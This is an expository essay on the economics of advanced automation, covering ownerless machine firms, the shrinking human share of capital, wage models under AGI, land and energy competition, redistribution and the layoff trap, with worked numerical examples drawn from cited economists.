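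Investment could replace spending by human buyers, since the money owners save normally finances new machines. Imas adds this in a second version of the model, where investment starts at 15% of output and would have to exceed 50% to keep output at 100 after labour's share collapses. Interest rates would have to drop far enough for firms to want that many machines, and if they cannot, output falls to about 37. In the robot economy, by contrast, firms invest everything because their only goal is to get more robots.

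Imas also describes a slower decline, modeled in *Robots Are Us* by Seth Benzell and colleagues. In the model, young people save part of their wages, and those savings fund the capital stock. When software lasts longer, old code competes with new programmers, wages drop, and the young save less. In one simulation, national income first rises by 7.8% and then settles 4.2% below where it began, with 65% less capital. When the same simulation is run with a much higher saving rate, people end up permanently better off.

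He concludes that AI probably won't make output shrink. For that to happen, labour's share would have to collapse almost completely, the rich would have to run out of things to want, and governments would have to do nothing. He expects weak demand only to slow growth. But workers who have lost their income are in trouble whether the machines stand idle or make more machines, so even where the objection about customers is right, it gives them little reassurance.

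### Why competition might favour firms that pay people nothing

Salvador Pueyo, an ecologist at the University of Barcelona, suggested in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2018) how a closed machine economy could develop without anyone wanting it. In his thought experiment, engineers can already make AI pursue the goals they give it. Governments follow what he calls neoliberal policies, which means they mainly create and support markets and avoid interfering in them.

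Firms grow mainly out of the earnings they keep, according to the economists he draws on, so competition should favour firms that keep more. For all firms together, he writes retained earnings as

RE = F − w·L − (i + δ)·K − g

F is the value of what firms produce, which depends partly on natural resources and the state of the environment. The wage bill is the wage rate w times the amount of labour L. K is capital, including intelligent machines. Firms pay households i in dividends and interest for each unit of capital, and δ is the rate at which capital wears out. g is taxes minus what governments pay back to firms. Every deduction in the equation except wear is a way for income to reach people.

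Two hypothetical firms show how this would work. Both start with $1 billion of capital and earn 20% a year on it after wages, taxes and depreciation. One pays half of its earnings to shareholders and grows by 10% a year, while the other reinvests everything and grows by 20%. After ten years the first has $2.6 billion of capital and the second has $6.2 billion, although they are equally good at their business.

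Pueyo applies the same reasoning to each deduction. Wages would drop to what workers need to survive and work, or to nothing if machines were cheaper. Dividends to households would drop towards zero, because firms owned by nobody or by other firms would outgrow the rest. (Dividends between firms cancel out when the equation covers all firms.) Governments would collect only what they could negotiate with firms in return for serving markets. Almost all demand would then come from firms buying from each other. This trade would have no purpose, but the firms taking part would be the ones that had survived.

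He does not expect all human work to disappear. Human labourers might remain cheaper for some simple jobs, because people are made of common materials that nature recycles, while machines need scarce metals. Senior managers would be easier to replace, and he does not expect wealth to protect anyone. This gives him some hope, because the rich would have their own reason to change the system.

It is less clear that competition would work against ownership itself. Shareholders of a firm that pays no dividends still own the company that keeps the money, so their shares are worth more, and they can sell some when they want cash. A firm that can never pay investors also has trouble raising outside money, which puts it at a disadvantage to rivals that can issue shares. Firms without ordinary owners already exist, such as the Danish brewer Carlsberg, which a foundation controls, and they have not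 driven out firms with shareholders. However, such foundations have human trustees who choose to give money away, and the firms Pueyo has in mind would have no such trustees.

Pueyo argues that people who expect to live on the profits of superintelligent firms would have a parasitic role, because they would be taking resources from something more capable than themselves. In nature, parasites take resources from organisms that process more information and have more control than they do. Most parasites die young, and their species survive by reproducing in great numbers. Humans could not make up for losses by having thousands of children, so Pueyo regards such payments as an "ecological anomaly" that competition would probably remove.

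The comparison leaves out the law. Unlike a tapeworm, a landlord who does no work holds legal title and can send for a bailiff if the rent isn't paid. Landlords and bondholders have lived on other people's work for centuries. His conclusion would follow only if the law allowed firms that no person controls, courts enforced those firms' contracts, and legislatures left them largely untaxed.

Pueyo makes some of these assumptions openly, since he defines the scenario by the near absence of social and political limits on markets. He expects governments that try to secure people a share to struggle, because countries that regulate are at a disadvantage in global competition, societies come to depend on the software, and nobody knows how to write rules for programs that do not yet exist. He recommends changing what markets reward, for instance by steering customers towards firms that pay higher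 wages and use fewer resources. His argument therefore identifies the direction of competitive pressure, but the outcome depends on how strongly governments resist it.

### How people's share of ownership could shrink

Firms do not have to abolish their shareholders for people to lose ground. The human ownership share is the fraction of productive capital whose returns belong to people, and it changes each year by roughly

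r − c − g

Here r is the rate of return on people's capital, c is the fraction of that capital they consume each year, and g, which stood for taxes in Pueyo's equation, is now the growth rate of all capital. Sahil Sharma's *Growth Without Us*, a paper from August 2026, considers the case in which r equals g. The human share then shrinks at the rate at which people consume their wealth. If they consume 2% a year, their share halves in about 35 years.

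Von Neumann's economy meets Sharma's condition because everything in it is reinvested. But if people own all the robots and consume 2% of the robots' value each year, the stock grows 2 percentage points more slowly than the rate of return, and people still own 100% of it. For their share to fall, some capital has to belong to an owner that consumes a smaller share of its capital than they do, such as a firm that nobody owns.

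If people and ownerless firms earn the same return and only people consume, the ratio of human to ownerless capital halves every 35 years. People who start with 99% of capital would still have 98% after 35 years, and would take about 230 years to fall to 50%. From there, they would fall to 33% in another 35 years. Their share would come close to halving in 35 years only once it was already small. The decline would therefore start slowly and be hard to detect at first.

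People could lose power only in relative terms, even as they grow richer. If robots return 20% a year and people consume 2% of what they own each year, their wealth grows by 18% a year, or more than 300-fold in 35 years.

The formula also qualifies Greenblatt's argument that people who save would keep their share of wealth. When r equals g, a billionaire who consumes 0.1% of her fortune each year would take about 700 years to lose half her share, while a pensioner who lives on 4% of his savings each year would lose half of his in 17 years. Human ownership could therefore last for a very long time while passing almost entirely to people who were already rich.

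Alexander expected people to remain the shareholders of last resort, but he thought they might deliberately create automated bodies that own wealth themselves. For example, a philanthropist could endow an automated charity to support research in mathematics. He reasoned that if such bodies held 0.1% of the money, they would have about 0.1% of the influence, and the economy would still mostly serve people.

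That holds only while the proportions stay fixed. A charity that put off all its spending and reinvested everything would take about 345 years to catch up with people who consumed 2% of their wealth each year, or about 69 years if they consumed 10%, which they could afford in a fast-growing economy. Either is enough time for a legislature to change the law on charities, if the legislature still answers to people.

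*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes a related scenario in which AI systems keep the proceeds of their own work, whereas in most of the paper's analysis those proceeds go to AI companies with human owners. People and AI systems accumulate machines side by side in a dual economy. The AI systems respect human property, but because they do almost all of the valuable thinking, the human share of the economy shrinks toward zero and all of the extra growth goes to the AI systems. This outcome follows from the decision to let AI systems keep what they earn, so a society that never allowed this would not reach it by that route.

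### Whether people could keep what they own

In an interview recorded in August 2025, the podcaster Rob Wiblin asked Duvenaud why human ownership of AI systems would not be strong protection, since the profits would go to people.

Duvenaud agreed that such arrangements would probably be part of any good outcome, but he compared their beneficiaries to the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats owned the land, had the political connections and knew many of the entrepreneurs, yet they mostly had no part in the huge new source of wealth that emerged. As far as he understood, they even became a little poorer in absolute terms.

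The comparison only partly fits his argument. Aristocrats lost ground to other people, who founded and owned the factories. If people own the AI systems that start the next generation of companies, the new wealth will still belong to people, though perhaps to different people. The example therefore supports a warning to today's rich more than a warning to humanity. It would apply to humanity if no one owned the new companies, as in Pueyo's scenario.

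Duvenaud's second worry, in his conversation with Wiblin, was about the enforcement of property rights. He imagined a small remnant of people who own, on paper, an economy thousands of times as large as today's, but who produce nothing, decide nothing and do not understand how it works. He thought it unclear whether anyone would keep respecting their ownership.

He expected the trouble to come late. At first nearly everything would get cheaper and better, and people might live for a long time in luxury but with little influence. Then, after the economy had doubled enough times, land or energy would become scarce again, and people would have to compete with machines for it. An acre that supports a few dozen people might by then support millions of digital minds, and the government or the machines might come to see human use of it as decadent. The length of the comfortable period would depend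 on the growth rate. An economy that grows by 3% a year takes more than 230 years to become a thousand times larger, while one that grows by 20% a year takes about 38.

Duvenaud puts the chance of losing much of what people value by 2100 at 70–80%, but he told Wiblin that this step was one of the fuzzier parts of the story. He said there were many reasons to think property rights might survive, and that keeping people alive would be very cheap. He had no decisive argument against the possibility that people could collect a small rent forever. In an economy a thousand times larger than today's, a rent of 1% of output would be ten times today's output.

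Taxes could secure such a rent without anyone having to own shares. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood consider a late stage in which AI systems produce most value and also use most of it for purposes other than human consumption. Taxes on wages and purchases would then raise very little. Korinek and Lockwood treat taxing AI capital as a harvesting problem, in which taking more now leaves a smaller stock to take from later. In a simple version of their model, the best annual tax rate on AI capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly about 4%.

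In the robot economy, 100 robots at 10 tonnes each are worth 1,000 tonnes, so this tax would bring people 40 tonnes in the first year. The stock of robots would still grow by 16% a year. Revenue would grow at the same rate, and within seven years it would exceed the 100 tonnes a year that people took in the earlier example. The tax requires a government that can collect it from the most productive entities in the economy and wants to spend the money on people. Korinek and Lockwood suggest starting before labour income disappears, with measures such as public investment funds that buy stakes in AI companies.

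Imas favours a similar fund, modelled on Alaska's, with shares that citizens cannot sell. The ban on selling protects people who would otherwise sell their only source of income in an emergency or lose it to fraud. But it does not stop the fund's share of the economy from shrinking if the fund pays out 4% of its value every year while other owners reinvest everything.

### Why GDP could mislead in either direction

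Decoupling means that output grows while welfare stays flat or falls because production no longer depends on people. Comparing GDP with measures of welfare may not reliably reveal it. Trammell argues that GDP is a poor guide to prosperity when technology changes this much. He accepts that GDP and prosperity go together across countries today, and over years and decades within a single country, but denies that they go together across different possible futures.

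The difficulty comes from how statisticians calculate growth. Real growth is an average of the growth rates of all goods, weighted by how much people spend on each. Trammell imagines an economy that produces only food, and produces 5% more of it each year. Then someone invents the string quartet, and the supply of performances rises by 1% a year. People still have all the food they would have had, and music as well, so they are better off. But once they spend half their money on music, measured growth is only 3%, and it falls toward 1% as food becomes so plentiful that people spend almost nothing on it.

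If the government then bans string quartets, people have the same food and no music, as if quartets had never existed. Yet measured GDP is lower than it would have been without them, because it still reflects the years of slow growth. GDP then grows by 5% a year again, so the ban raises the growth rate even though it makes people worse off.

If machines mainly invent new goods whose quantities grow slowly, people could become vastly richer while GDP growth looks ordinary. Trammell thinks machines will probably automate everything, but he puts the chance that growth never exceeds ten times its current rate at about one half. His octopus comparison would suggest growth millions of times faster than today's. GDP growth could also explode without making people much better off, as in the version of the robot economy where people receive no steel.

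*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) points out that GDP also counts the repair of damage as production. A city that pays to clean up after cyberattacks can show higher output than one that suffers none.

Even output that people do buy may be worth less than it seems. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that the cost of automating work is falling faster than the cost of checking it. If firms deploy AI whose work nobody can afford to check, the economy moves towards what they call a "Hollow Economy", full of products that only appear useful. For example, an automated clinic could issue a million diagnoses a day, and every one would count as output whether or not it was right.

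Trammell recommends choosing a measure to suit the question. He would track energy use to see how quickly civilisation is consuming its physical resources, but he prefers to measure human welfare by combining interest rates with the value people place on staying alive. In the robot economy, the simplest measure of human welfare is how many tonnes of steel go to people each year, and the robots' growth rate does not show this.

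## What full automation would do to wages and the price of necessities

People who own no machines get their share of an economy's output mainly through wages. If machines could do all their work, wages might fall until they no longer covered food and rent, or they might hold steady while the rest of the economy grew. Economists have built models that produce each result, and which one occurs depends largely on what production needs besides workers and computers.

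### Why total wages might stay above their old level

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do every kind of work people do. The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo argues in *We Won't be Missed* (2025) that wages need not fall when it arrives. He assumes that computers can do any job with a finite amount of computing power, or compute, and that the supply of compute grows without limit. For physical jobs, that amount includes the energy the machines use.

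Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, which must increase for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which need not. Bottleneck work includes producing food and energy, moving goods and doing science. Supplementary work might include live performance, hospitality and judging court cases.

Suppose people grew all the food and machines did everything else. The machines' output would grow every year while the harvest stayed the same, so an extra meal would become increasingly valuable. At some point, compute would be worth more in farming than in other uses, and some of it would move there. The same reasoning applies to every bottleneck, so machines eventually work in all of them. People may keep some supplementary jobs to themselves, because the compute needed to do those jobs is worth more elsewhere.

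From then on, a worker is worth the compute that she saves:

wage = A × C

Here C is the compute needed to replace a year of a worker's labor, and A is what one more unit of compute would produce. If replacing a bookkeeper takes 2 units a year and each unit could produce $30,000 of goods elsewhere, no employer will pay her more than $60,000 a year. Competition between employers keeps them from paying much less. In supplementary jobs that only people do, wages are below this limit, because firms would otherwise automate those jobs too.

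Both A and C settle at constant values, so the wage stops growing. For an invented economy with 100 such bookkeepers, the formula gives:

| Units of compute | Total output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | $12 million | $60,000 | 50% |
| 1,800 | $60 million | $60,000 | 10% |
| 19,800 | $600 million | $60,000 | 1% |

The labour share heads towards zero although nobody has taken a pay cut. This could take a while. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁸ operations per second and that all existing computers together perform about 10²¹. On the lowest estimate for the brain, compute would have to grow 8,000-fold to match 8 billion people, which takes 26 years if it doubles every two years. (Replacing a worker could take much more or less compute than her brain uses.)

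To show that total wages end up at least as high as before AGI, Restrepo imagines sending a small group of workers to a zone where nobody uses AGI. They produce as much there as they did before AGI. The rest of the economy loses what they were adding, which in a competitive market equals their wages. If the group produced more in the zone than it earned outside, somebody could already have raised total output by moving it there. So wages outside must be at least as high as what workers produced before AGI.

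This guarantee covers the sum of all wages, so individual workers can still lose. A surgeon's pay might fall while a cleaner's rises, if tidying a cluttered room takes more compute than an operation. Workers also earn a premium while only people can do a bottleneck job, but they lose it once machines can do the job. Restrepo expects a smooth transition if compute is the scarce resource, because firms then automate gradually and total wages rise throughout. If know-how is scarce and compute is plentiful, wages in an occupation can drop suddenly when its last task is automated.

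The argument also requires that the workers in the zone need no resources that the machines also use. Restrepo's proof starts from an economy with no compute, where workers produce everything by themselves. He acknowledges that if production also needs other finite resources, the zone would have to compete for them and the proof would fail.

### Why wages might rise and then collapse

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Korinek and Suh start with an economy where people already use a lot of machinery. They divide work into small tasks and rank them by complexity, measured by how much compute a machine needs to do them. Machines can do every task below a certain level of complexity, and that level rises each year. The tasks complement one another, so doing more of one makes the others more valuable.

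Automation at first raises wages in this economy. Machines do more tasks cheaply, and people concentrate on the remaining ones, where they are scarce. But well before the last task is automated, there are more workers than the remaining tasks need. The extra workers compete directly with machines, and everybody's wage drops to what a machine earns. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, with ten machines for each worker, wages rise until machines can do a little over 80% of tasks, and then drop by about 85%.

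They simulated four scenarios:

| Scenario | Tasks that machines take over | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year | Grow by about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, the rest slowly | Collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

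Their starting values make it possible to work out how large the fall is. If machines learned every task at once and nobody built any more of them, the economy's income would change as follows:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| Income from machines | 0.7 | 2.3 |
| Total | 2.1 | 2.8 |

A family that owned an average amount of machinery would be about 30% richer, but one that lived on wages alone would lose 64% of its income. Building more machines later would not restore the lost income.

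Restrepo's zone shows why the two models disagree. Korinek and Suh's workers would need to take their tools into the zone, but once machines can do any task, those tools become much more valuable elsewhere and their rent roughly triples. The workers would still produce 2.1 in the zone but would owe 2.3 in rent. Workers who owned their tools could carry on as before.

Restrepo notes that even if land were scarce, wages and rents added together would still rise, and that "we own these other factors just as we own labor". That is true of people as a group, but a tenant farmer doesn't own the land he works.

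Wages also depend on whether saving keeps pace with automation. More saving pays for more machines, which makes the workers who do the remaining tasks scarce again. With Korinek and Suh's numbers, wages keep growing in the long run as long as machines take over less than 18% of the remaining tasks each year, and they grow fastest when that rate is 9%. These thresholds assume an economy that would grow by 18% a year once fully automated, so they are an illustration rather than a forecast.

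A collapse in wages might not be permanent if machines also did research. Better technology would make people as well as machines more productive, so wages could start to rise again even while labour's share of income kept shrinking. Wages recover this way in an extension of Korinek and Suh's model, and the equations in Restrepo's extension of his own model imply the same. Korinek and Suh expect fixed resources to eventually slow both research and production.

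Machines might never take over the last human tasks. According to *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025), people will keep part of an essential physical job if total compute is capped below what replacing all of them would take. But Restrepo cites an estimate that compute could eventually reach 10⁵⁴ operations per second, compared with at most about 10²⁸ for all human brains. The objection therefore holds only if chips or energy run short long before compute reaches that level.

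Wages might fall even if people keep a few tasks. In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026), labour income near full automation depends on how fast human-only work shrinks and how much AI helps people do the work that remains. If human-only work shrank from 20% to 2% of tasks, the effect of AI's help would have to be ten times as large to keep labour income unchanged, other things being equal.

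### How machines could bid up land, energy and food

Wages buy less when necessities cost more, and some necessities depend on things that can't be manufactured, such as land. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, Korinek and Stiglitz consider an economy that needs land and has machines that can replace workers. As the number of machines grows, demand rises for a fixed amount of land, real wages fall, and landowners collect the gains.

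Korinek and Suh added a fixed resource that receives 10% of income to their business-as-usual scenario, in which wages would otherwise rise forever. With this resource, wages peak after about 10 years. After 25 years labour is no longer scarce, although there are still tasks that only people can do.

In slides for the Technology Policy Institute, Korinek (2021) pointed out that wages could fall below what a person needs to survive, because competition sets a replaceable worker's wage at the cost of using a machine instead. Korinek and Stiglitz add that employers might not hire people even at that wage, because workers who cannot afford to eat cannot do the job.

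Machines could raise the price of wheat by using the land it grows on. Suppose a hectare yields 8 tonnes a year, which sell for $200 a tonne. The $1,600 covers $400 in rent and $1,200 for seed, fuel and labour. Firms that want land for solar panels and data centres then offer $5,200 a hectare. Farmers give up their fields and wheat gets scarcer, until the price reaches $800 a tonne and a farmer can match the offer. Even if robots cut the $1,200 to zero, wheat would still have to sell for $650 a tonne to cover the rent.

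Suppose a household earns $40,000 and spends half of it on food and housing. Its income then doubles to $80,000, while food and housing become four times as expensive. If it still spends half its income on them, its $40,000 buys what $10,000 used to, which is half as much as before. Keeping its old home and diet would take the entire $80,000. The household might manage that if machines had made everything else almost free, but otherwise it would be worse off despite earning twice as much.

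Cheap machine-made goods can push up rents. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, a 2026 paper, shows that in a simple economy this happens exactly when people end up spending less on those goods in total. If their price drops by 90% and a family that used to spend $20,000 on them buys five times as many, it saves $10,000 and can offer more for a house. If it buys fifteen times as many, it spends $30,000 and has less left for housing.

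Korinek and Stiglitz also describe a longer race between people and AI systems that no person owns. Like Duvenaud, they expect goods to be cheap at first, while the systems mostly need things like silicon, but they expect competition for land and energy later. The population could shrink without anyone starving if more and more couples decide they can't afford the space and education they want for their children.

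Unlike this race, the competition for wheat fields doesn't require people to lose ownership of AI, because human owners of data centres could outbid farmers just as easily. A better objection is that AI could also increase supply. Restrepo expects it to help provide more energy and usable land, which would limit how far wages could fall. For food prices to rise fourfold, demand from machines would therefore have to grow faster than supply for a long time, and none of these models estimates how likely that is.

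### When people would end up poorer

Three conditions have to hold together for people to become poorer in absolute terms:

- Machines can do nearly all paid work for less than people now earn.
- People and machines both need something scarce, such as land, energy or tools.
- People who lose their wages get too little income from property or from the state.

If machines stayed more expensive than people, employers would have no reason to cut wages. If people needed none of the resources that machines use, they could keep working for one another, as Restrepo's workers do in the zone. If people owned enough of the scarce resources, higher rents would raise their income. The family that owns the wheat field receives thirteen times its old rent, so it can easily afford more expensive bread.

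The conditions can hold for some people and not for others. A homeowner with a pension fund might do well in a city where a tenant can no longer pay for a room. Average income would hide this difference, and so would average wages if a few workers with skills that machines lacked earned enormous salaries. Employment data from 2025 and 2026 cannot show which model is right, because no economy has come close to full automation.

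### What redistribution could do

Most of these economists think redistribution could prevent the losses. Restrepo suggests a universal income, or treating compute as a public resource and sharing out its returns. Korinek and Stiglitz favour taxing land and other things in fixed supply, because taxing them does not reduce their supply. They reason that the winners from technological progress gain more than the losers lose, so the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off.

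As the economy grows, restoring workers' old income takes a smaller share of the income from machines. In Korinek and Suh's model, it would take 39% right after full automation and 4% once there were ten times as many machines. Taxing machines would slow the growth in their number, so the real cost is higher than these figures, but a rich automated economy could still afford it.

Redistribution would also give people a say in what the machines produce. The computer scientist David McAllester (2026), in *Alignment of a Total Automation Economy*, compares purchases to votes. He imagines an economy that has no human workers or managers and aims to maximise what people buy, weighted by the prices they pay. Goods that only machines use, such as steel or engines, have no value in themselves. Using a theorem he traces to the Soviet economist Leonid Kantorovich, he shows that a planner can price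 these goods by how much they contribute to things people buy. In the best plan, every running process breaks even at those prices, and no idle process could make a profit. Separate profit-seeking programs could therefore run such an economy and still serve its customers.

A closed loop of robots and steel would have no value under this goal, because none of its output reaches a person. McAllester assumes this goal, but warns that the economy might drift away from it as technology changes. Pueyo's ownerless firms, by contrast, would grow by selling to one another at whatever prices they agreed on.

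Rich people also have more influence over what gets made because they can spend more. If one person has $1,000,000 to spend and 99 others have $1,000 each, the rich person has 91% of the spending money, and the machines might build a yacht before a clinic. McAllester thinks prices would better reflect what people value if everyone had the same basic income, although he leaves fairness out of his mathematics.

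Money alone might not secure necessities in fixed supply, because it can help people outbid machine firms for land but cannot create more land. If rents rise fourfold, a basic income that once covered the rent on a flat will cover only a quarter of it. Korinek and Stiglitz therefore propose adjusting payments regularly to the price of scarce resources, or giving people permanent rights to some land and energy. They would restrict the sale of those rights, because AI systems might be more patient than people and able to offer more than the land is worth to its human owner.

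Like a tax on AI capital, these remedies all need a government that can collect the money against the owners' wishes and wants to spend it on people. A company can build its next data centre abroad, although land cannot be moved. The recipients would also have lost the power to strike for the money. Restrepo observes that the economy would collapse today if half of all people stopped working, whereas in his AGI economy they "would not be missed". Recipients would have to rely on votes, courts, or whatever share of productive capital they still owned.

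Korinek and Lockwood advised starting before labour income disappears, but voters might not see the need that early, because wages are still rising at that stage in the baseline AGI scenario. In the aggressive scenario, wages collapse after about three years, which is shorter than one term of many parliaments.

A government could instead keep some work for people. Korinek and Suh give priests, judges and lawmakers as examples. They also calculate what would happen if a government slowed automation to make wages grow as fast as possible. In the 20-year scenario, it would start doing so around year 14. Wages would then keep growing, but the country would give up more and more output, eventually almost all of what full automation could have produced. Redistribution would sacrifice far less output. Slowing automation has one advantage over redistribution, because employers would still need people,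 so people could still refuse to work.

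## Why firms and states might keep automating when all of them lose

A firm that sells to the public has a selfish reason to dislike mass layoffs, because other firms' workers are its customers. But in the model Falk and Tsoukalas present in *The AI Layoff Trap* (March 2026), firms all automate so much that each earns less than if all had stopped earlier, even though every firm knows that lost pay means lost sales.

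### How the layoff trap works

Suppose ten firms sell consumer goods and pay $100,000 a year for each job. Software can do a job for $30,000, which saves the firm s = $70,000. The worker who loses the job finds other income worth 30% of the old pay, and so is $70,000 poorer. Workers spend half their income on the ten firms' products, so the firms together lose ℓ = $35,000 in sales. The ten firms share sales equally, so the firm that cut the job loses only $3,500 and its rivals lose the rest.

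Some jobs are harder to hand to software than others. In the model, handing over the next job costs k times the share of jobs that the firm has already automated. With k at $100,000, the next job costs $35,000 to hand over once a firm has automated 35% of its jobs. The firm continues until this cost equals what it gains from the job, which is the saving minus its own share of the lost sales. If N is the number of firms, each one automates

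(s − ℓ/N) ÷ k = (70,000 − 3,500) ÷ 100,000 = 66.5%

of its jobs. A single owner of all ten firms would count the whole loss of sales and stop at

(s − ℓ) ÷ k = (70,000 − 35,000) ÷ 100,000 = 35%

Automation above 35% is over-automation, meaning it exceeds the level that would be best for the firms as a group. At 35%, each firm earns about 6.1% of a wage ($6,100) more per job than if no firm had automated, averaged over all its jobs. At 66.5%, it earns only 1.2% ($1,200) more. The extra automation hurts workers more than owners, since workers' total income falls by 47% at 66.5%, compared with 25% at 35%.

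The firms in this example still gain a little from automation. If displaced workers found no other income, the firms would automate 65% of jobs, and each would earn $8,100 less per job than if none of them had used the software.

Competition makes the problem worse, because a firm in a crowded market bears a smaller part of the damage it causes. With the original numbers, two firms would automate 52.5% of jobs. A thousand firms would automate nearly 70%, and their gain would almost disappear. Falk and Tsoukalas find that better AI also widens the gap. If software produces more per job than a person, each firm hopes to take customers from its rivals by automating faster, but because they all do this, no firm's market share changes.

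### Why foresight and agreements do not help

The firms in this model make no mistakes. They know every number above, including the damage they do to one another. The table shows what one firm gains per job, compared with a market where nobody automates, when it chooses between 35% and 66.5%:

| | The other nine automate 35% | The other nine automate 66.5% |
|---|---|---|
| It automates 35% | $6,100 | −$3,800 |
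| It automates 66.5% | $11,100 | $1,200 |

Automating 66.5% is a dominant strategy because it earns the firm about $5,000 more per job whatever the others do. A manager who read the paper and held back alone would turn a small gain into a loss, and her restraint would earn each of the nine rivals an extra $1,100 per job.

If the managers met and promised to stop at 35%, each would still earn more by breaking the promise, whether or not she expected the others to keep it. Falk and Tsoukalas therefore distinguish the trap from a coordination failure, which people can often solve by talking. Two friends who lose each other in a railway station both want to meet, so a phone call is enough. Each manager does best when the other nine hold back and she doesn't, so the ten have no such shared interest.

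A partial agreement would help somewhat but would be hard to maintain. If five of the ten firms acted in their joint interest, they would automate 52.5% of their jobs. These members would earn about $2,100 per job, while the five outsiders would earn about $3,600. A member who left would earn about $2,600 per job, even after the remaining four adjusted their plans.

In many industries, firms that compete year after year can enforce an informal agreement by punishing whoever breaks it. Falk and Tsoukalas doubt that this would work for automation. A firm cannot easily see how much of its work a rival has automated, and a rival that has rebuilt its business around software cannot easily go back, so the punishment would come too late. Unpopular Front's *marx keynes and ai* presents their argument as a version of Marx's claim that competition coerces capitalists regardless of what they would prefer.

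### What taxes and basic income would change

In the model, a policy can slow automation only if it changes what a firm gains from automating one more job. A basic income does not, because people receive and spend it no matter how many jobs a particular firm cuts. It raises every firm's sales by the same amount and leaves the automated share at 66.5%. The higher profits might attract new firms, which would make over-automation slightly worse. People would still be better off with the payment, and Falk and Tsoukalas recommend it alongside other measures.

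A tax on profits fails for a similar reason. If the government takes 30% of profit, the firm keeps 70% of whatever it earns, so the choice that gave the highest profit before tax still gives the highest profit after it.

Giving workers shares in their firms does more, since they spend part of their dividends on the firms' products. But even if workers received all the profits, the automated share would fall only from 66.5% to 63.6%, because most of their spending would go to rival firms. Retraining helps in proportion to how much pay displaced workers recover. If they all found jobs that paid as well as their old ones, sales would not fall and there would be no trap.

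A tax on each automated job is the only policy in the model that removes the whole distortion. It charges the firm for the sales its rivals lose:

ℓ × (1 − 1/N) = 35,000 × 0.9 = $31,500

Firms would then stop at 35%. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) places this proposal within older research on robot taxes and whether tax systems favour machines over workers. The nearest real example is South Korea, which cut a tax credit for investment in automation. One evaluation suggested that the cut could be a cost-effective way to create jobs.

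Whether firms would want the tax depends on who gets the money, which is about $11,000 per job, averaged over all jobs. Compared with no automation, each firm gains the full $6,100 if the government returns the money to firms in equal amounts, but loses $4,900 if the government keeps it. If the government pays the money to displaced workers, who spend half of it on the firms' products, each firm gains about $600. That is less than the $1,200 it gains in the trap, so firms would have no reason to ask for the tax, even though it would make the workers much better off.

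### How strong the trap would be in practice

*We don't need to just make up fantasy stories* criticises a similar scenario, in which layoffs lead to ever more layoffs. It argues that falling prices act as a brake, because when supply rises, goods get cheaper and people buy more of them. This is a good argument against an endless spiral, but Falk and Tsoukalas do not predict one. Their firms settle at 66.5%, and prices have already fallen by then, because the firms produce as much as before while their customers have less to spend.

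The objection limits what the model shows. A pensioner with an unchanged income can buy more at the lower prices. Falk and Tsoukalas count profits and pay in money, and they acknowledge that this understates what people can buy when AI is more productive than workers. They show that owners and workers could both earn less, but not that the population as a whole would consume less.

The size of the trap also depends on how much spending disappears. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) finds that other sources of demand make up for most of the loss to exposed workers. But share ownership is concentrated, so only a limited part of the profits from AI turns into consumption. Falk and Tsoukalas study a single market over a single period, which they think understates the problem because a laid-off worker spends less in other markets too. It could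 also overstate the problem, because money that leaves one industry may pay wages in another, such as data-centre construction.

Difficult integration weakens the trap too. In Harvard Gazette's *Why AI hasn’t triggered mass layoffs — yet* (2026), Joseph Fuller of Harvard Business School estimates that AI could automate or assist with 41% of work tasks, but says that only about a third of firms' experiments with it succeed. In the model, this means a high k. Doubling k halves the automated share to 33% and the best share to 17.5%, so the gap between them also halves. Fuller expects adoption to rise as cheaper and more specialised AI agents arrive, which would widen the gap again. Falk and Tsoukalas describe the trap as a vulnerability and do not claim that the economy is already in it.

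### When talking could help after all

*The Reverse Big Push* (Banerjee and Wang, August 2026), a reply, questions whether automation is always the dominant strategy. It considers services such as law or design, where a firm can either combine AI with a human team or use AI to replace part of the team. The firm has to pay the team even when orders are low, whereas it pays for software only when it uses it. But the team earns more from each customer, for instance by tailoring the work or taking responsibility for it. Keeping people is therefore profitable when there are many customers, and the number of customers depends on how many other firms keep people.

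Suppose each firm's team costs $1 million a year, and replacing 70% of it would save $700,000. A firm that keeps its human team makes 25 cents more profit on each dollar of demand than one that automates, and workers spend half of their pay in the local market. If every firm keeps its team, demand is $3 million per firm. The team's advantage is worth $750,000, which is more than automating would save, so each firm does better to keep it. If every firm automates, the lost wages reduce demand to $2.65 million per firm. The advantage is then worth only $662,500, so each firm does better to automate. The same firms with the same technology can end up with either outcome, but they earn more with human teams.

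Because this is a coordination failure, the outcome depends on what firms expect. A law firm that expects its neighbours to automate may do so first because it anticipates a poorer market, and its own layoffs help to make the market poorer. If firms expect a recovery, they can rebuild their teams from the same starting point. The government might need to subsidise human teams only for a limited time, until enough firms have rehired that each one's hiring makes the others' worthwhile. Wages also fall as firms automate, which makes rehiring cheaper but leaves workers with less to spend. Banerjee and Wang find that both outcomes remain possible as long as the loss of spending outweighs the savings on wages.

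Their result and the layoff trap describe different conditions. Firms cannot solve the problem by talking to each other if human teams earn nothing extra from additional customers, or if payrolls add too little to local demand. Which description fits may depend on the quality of AI. In an illustration with American data on professional services, Banerjee and Wang find that firms keep their teams when the software needs a lot of supervision. When it is more autonomous, whether a firm automates depends on what the others do, and when it is more autonomous still, every firm automates regardless. If that is right, firms could solve the problem by agreement only for a limited period as AI improves.

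### A tension with the closed machine economy

The layoff trap exists because firms still need human buyers, whereas a closed machine economy, in which machine-run firms sell only to one another, would not need them. The two arguments cannot hold at full strength at the same time.

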